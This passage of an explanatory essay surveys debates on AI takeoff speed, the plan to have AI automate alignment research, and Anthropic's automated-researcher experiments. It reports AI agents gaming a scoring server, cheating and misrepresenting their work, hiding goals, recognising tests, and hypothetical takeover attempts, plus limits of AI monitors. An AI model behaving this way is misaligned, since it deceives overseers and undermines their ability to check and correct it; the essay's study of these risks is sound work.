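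Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moving continuously from one situation to the other doesn't remove the need to generalise between them. The two are partly addressing different dangers. Small steps limit how much the system changes from one model to the next, which helps more if the danger comes from new abilities than if it comes from an old tendency that the system now has an opportunity to act on.

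Even that opportunity might arrive gradually. One participant in the discussion suggested that a system with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected stronger rivals later. The attempt would probably fail and serve as a warning. But a more patient system would wait, so researchers would learn mostly from impatient or clumsy ones. Another participant worried that people could study only systems too weak to hide their goals reliably, while their methods had to work on much stronger ones. Models also increasingly recognise when people are testing them, which weakens the evidence from tests.

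Early failures help only if developers learn to prevent them. One of Barak's critics asked AI companies to show that they could nearly eliminate failures, such as deleting a user's code by mistake, on tasks well within their models' abilities. The request is reasonable because it tests the optimists' methods where they should work best. Companies haven't met that standard, since AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work.

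### A smooth curve with large steps

Progress can be continuous and still too fast to learn from. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay by Scott Alexander, compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where every millimetre is almost level with the next. In the Tom Davidson model it discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

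In the 17-month calculation from the growth model described earlier, software becomes about 1.6 times as efficient in the first three months and about 14 times as efficient in the last three. A safety team that needed three months to study an AI model would finish its first study while the results were still fairly current, but by the end of its last study, the company would have moved far beyond the system the team had studied.

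A company also doesn't train a new model at every point on the curve. If it trained one every three months, it would train about six over the whole period. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, using a 14-fold gain in efficiency to train a better model would add about 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released at least four models between those two, but this company would make a gain of that size without any intermediate models that could fail first.

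In the slower case worked out earlier, with r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and researchers would have plenty of time to study each model. So the strength of Barak's reply, like the pace of the transition, depends partly on r, which is badly measured. The reply's strength also depends on how often companies train new models and whether they let safety researchers study one before starting the next.

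### Having AI do the safety work

AI could also speed up safety research. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, Rob Wiblin said every major AI company plans to use AI, once it becomes powerful and dangerous, to work out how to make AI safe. Cotra calls the period when this would have to happen "crunch time". It begins when AI automates AI research, ends when uncontrollably powerful superintelligence arrives, and might last a year or less. In that time, companies would have to move a lot of AI labour from improving AI to alignment, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and better political decision-making.

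Cotra doesn't find the plan absurd, because people have often used a technology to solve the problems it caused. Cars, for example, helped both criminals and the police. She is fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to help manage the risks from the next. But cars didn't speed up every other technology at once, and the police had decades to adapt.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a practical reason to have AI do alignment research in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. If alignment needs a lot of work in a short time, human researchers may be too few and too slow. Barak also wants AI to do more safety research, but in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* he doubts that it will solve the problem at the last moment. He doesn't expect a clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale use of powerful agents. He also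 thinks safety will require many imperfect layers of protection, rather than one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could discover.

Anthropic's experiment with AI safety researchers, mentioned earlier, is some of the best evidence on whether the plan could work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), chose a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model with half a billion parameters acted as the teacher and a stronger one with four billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the models a training method recovered:

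PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". The student's best score is what it achieves after training on the correct answers. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. The student would then be right 64.6% of the time with the human researchers' PGR of 23%, and 79.4% of the time with the agents' 97%. The human researchers had tuned four existing methods, while the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, could try any method.

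The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction and let the copies share their findings. Without separate directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. The copies also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers had expected some of the successful methods to fail.

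Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set up that trial poorly. Even so, the result is a small, harmless example of the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because a method that did very well in the laboratory gave no clear benefit on a larger system.

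The comparison with people also favours the agents, which could send their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some used this to game the test in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The server could score the predictions because it had the correct answers, which people wouldn't have when supervising a superintelligence on questions they can't answer themselves.

Anthropic's second experiment came closer to the real plan. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026, Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Depending on the behaviour, it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On deception it averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. However, the researchers had at most eight hours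 and couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% in the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, because a weaker system would have to align a stronger one during the transition. But the early Opus model couldn't have taken control from humans, and the benchmarks covered only faults that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive much more reinforcement learning on other tasks, which they would have to do if companies kept training the same models to become more capable.

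### Checking work that people can't judge

For now, people can follow what the agents do. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward AI agents only for results. This could lead to what they call "alien science", in which methods score well but nobody can explain why. One remedy they suggest is to train the agents to make their work easy to follow.

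Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He compares a superintelligence's plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physics that nobody had discovered. The only complete test of a claim that an AI system will stay safe after it becomes more powerful is to make the system more powerful. Such a claim is therefore different from a completed puzzle or a computer-checked proof, which people can often check even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

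There may be too much safety work for people to check, even when they understand it. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 safety results a month, 10 of them have a serious flaw, and people have time to check 20 chosen at random. Even if the reviewers never miss a flaw in what they check, they have only about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the flawed results. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less AI research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults.

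Companies can use AI to do the checking. In the August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). The researchers are cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because current models still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but they warn that later models may not. An AI checker might also share the faults of the system it is checking, especially if both come from the same model. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

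### What companies have promised

The plan also needs companies to carry it out. At the time of Cotra's interview, none had committed to putting a particular share of its AI labour into safety during crunch time. The thresholds in the leading companies' safety frameworks do not commit them to this either. A company could secure its models, publish a risk assessment and still put almost all of its AI labour into building the next model.

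Competition would make a voluntary promise hard to keep. Suppose two companies are evenly matched, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If the first moves half of its AI researchers to safety and the second moves a tenth, the second will at first advance 1.8 times as fast. The first company might soon fall behind, and its safety research would then help only if its rival used the results.

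Governments could reduce this pressure by applying the same rule to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or support safety research with prizes, tax incentives and computing power. A fixed quota for safety work would be hard to enforce, because the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also more useful for AI research.

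### Problems that can't wait for later AI

Some people would also leave most other problems to AI, arguing that nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned and that it can solve the rest if it is aligned. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, but not work on problems that arise before superintelligence or on solutions that will no longer be available by then.

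| Task | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Largely | AI could soon make the early work irrelevant |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though some people should learn about it now |
| Preventing someone from using AI to seize a country | No | It could happen before superintelligence, which the new ruler might then control |
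| Setting norms for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting them now, and they may last |
| Choosing responsible leaders | No | Political terms and company appointments usually last years |
| Agreeing to share power afterwards | No | The winner would have little reason to agree |

The last row depends on neither side knowing who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once either side knows it has won, it has much less to gain from a deal. An agreement would still need a way to make the winner keep its word, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard, though AI might help.

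Early work can also make AI useful for these problems sooner. Procurement and data rules prevent many officials from using the best models for sensitive work. Changing those rules now could give a government months of good advice that it would otherwise miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers, so that nobody can keep putting off a response.

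### Do safety researchers neglect the period?

In 2022, Soares wrote that almost nobody was working on the hardest part of alignment, and that nearly all research proposals assumed it away or directed attention elsewhere. As a claim about attention, this now looks out of date. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were already worried about automated AI research, and Anthropic has run experiments aimed at the problem of supervising smarter systems. These experiments still use systems from before the sharp left turn, but so would any experiment that people could safely run, so this isn't evidence of neglect.

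The pessimists' case is also incomplete. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions unsettled, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answer affects how likely the first critical try is to succeed, because years of capable but controllable AI would give researchers much more to work with than a few rushed months.

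Researchers who study the period may still be wrong about what it will be like. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum essay, looks back at developments that its author failed to foresee. People concerned about AI risk used to debate at length whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer. Companies instead connected gradually improving models to the internet and sold access to them, which made much of that debate irrelevant. Many of the same people were unprepared for how much ChatGPT would change public opinion. In both cases, they had thought about what AI could do but paid too little attention to how people would react.

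The essay recommends checking whether each forecast describes a believable world, perhaps by writing out detailed scenarios. A forecast should look suspicious if AI causes several alarming accidents while governments and customers carry on as before, or if companies keep an extremely profitable system unreleased for years. The essay also warns that progress may not stay gradual throughout just because it has been gradual so far.

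A commenter pointed to publications from 2015 and 2018 that had described the main development the author missed. They argued that companies would have strong financial reasons to release increasingly capable AI, whether or not it could escape. Another reader owned the book containing the 2018 version but had never read as far as chapter 22.
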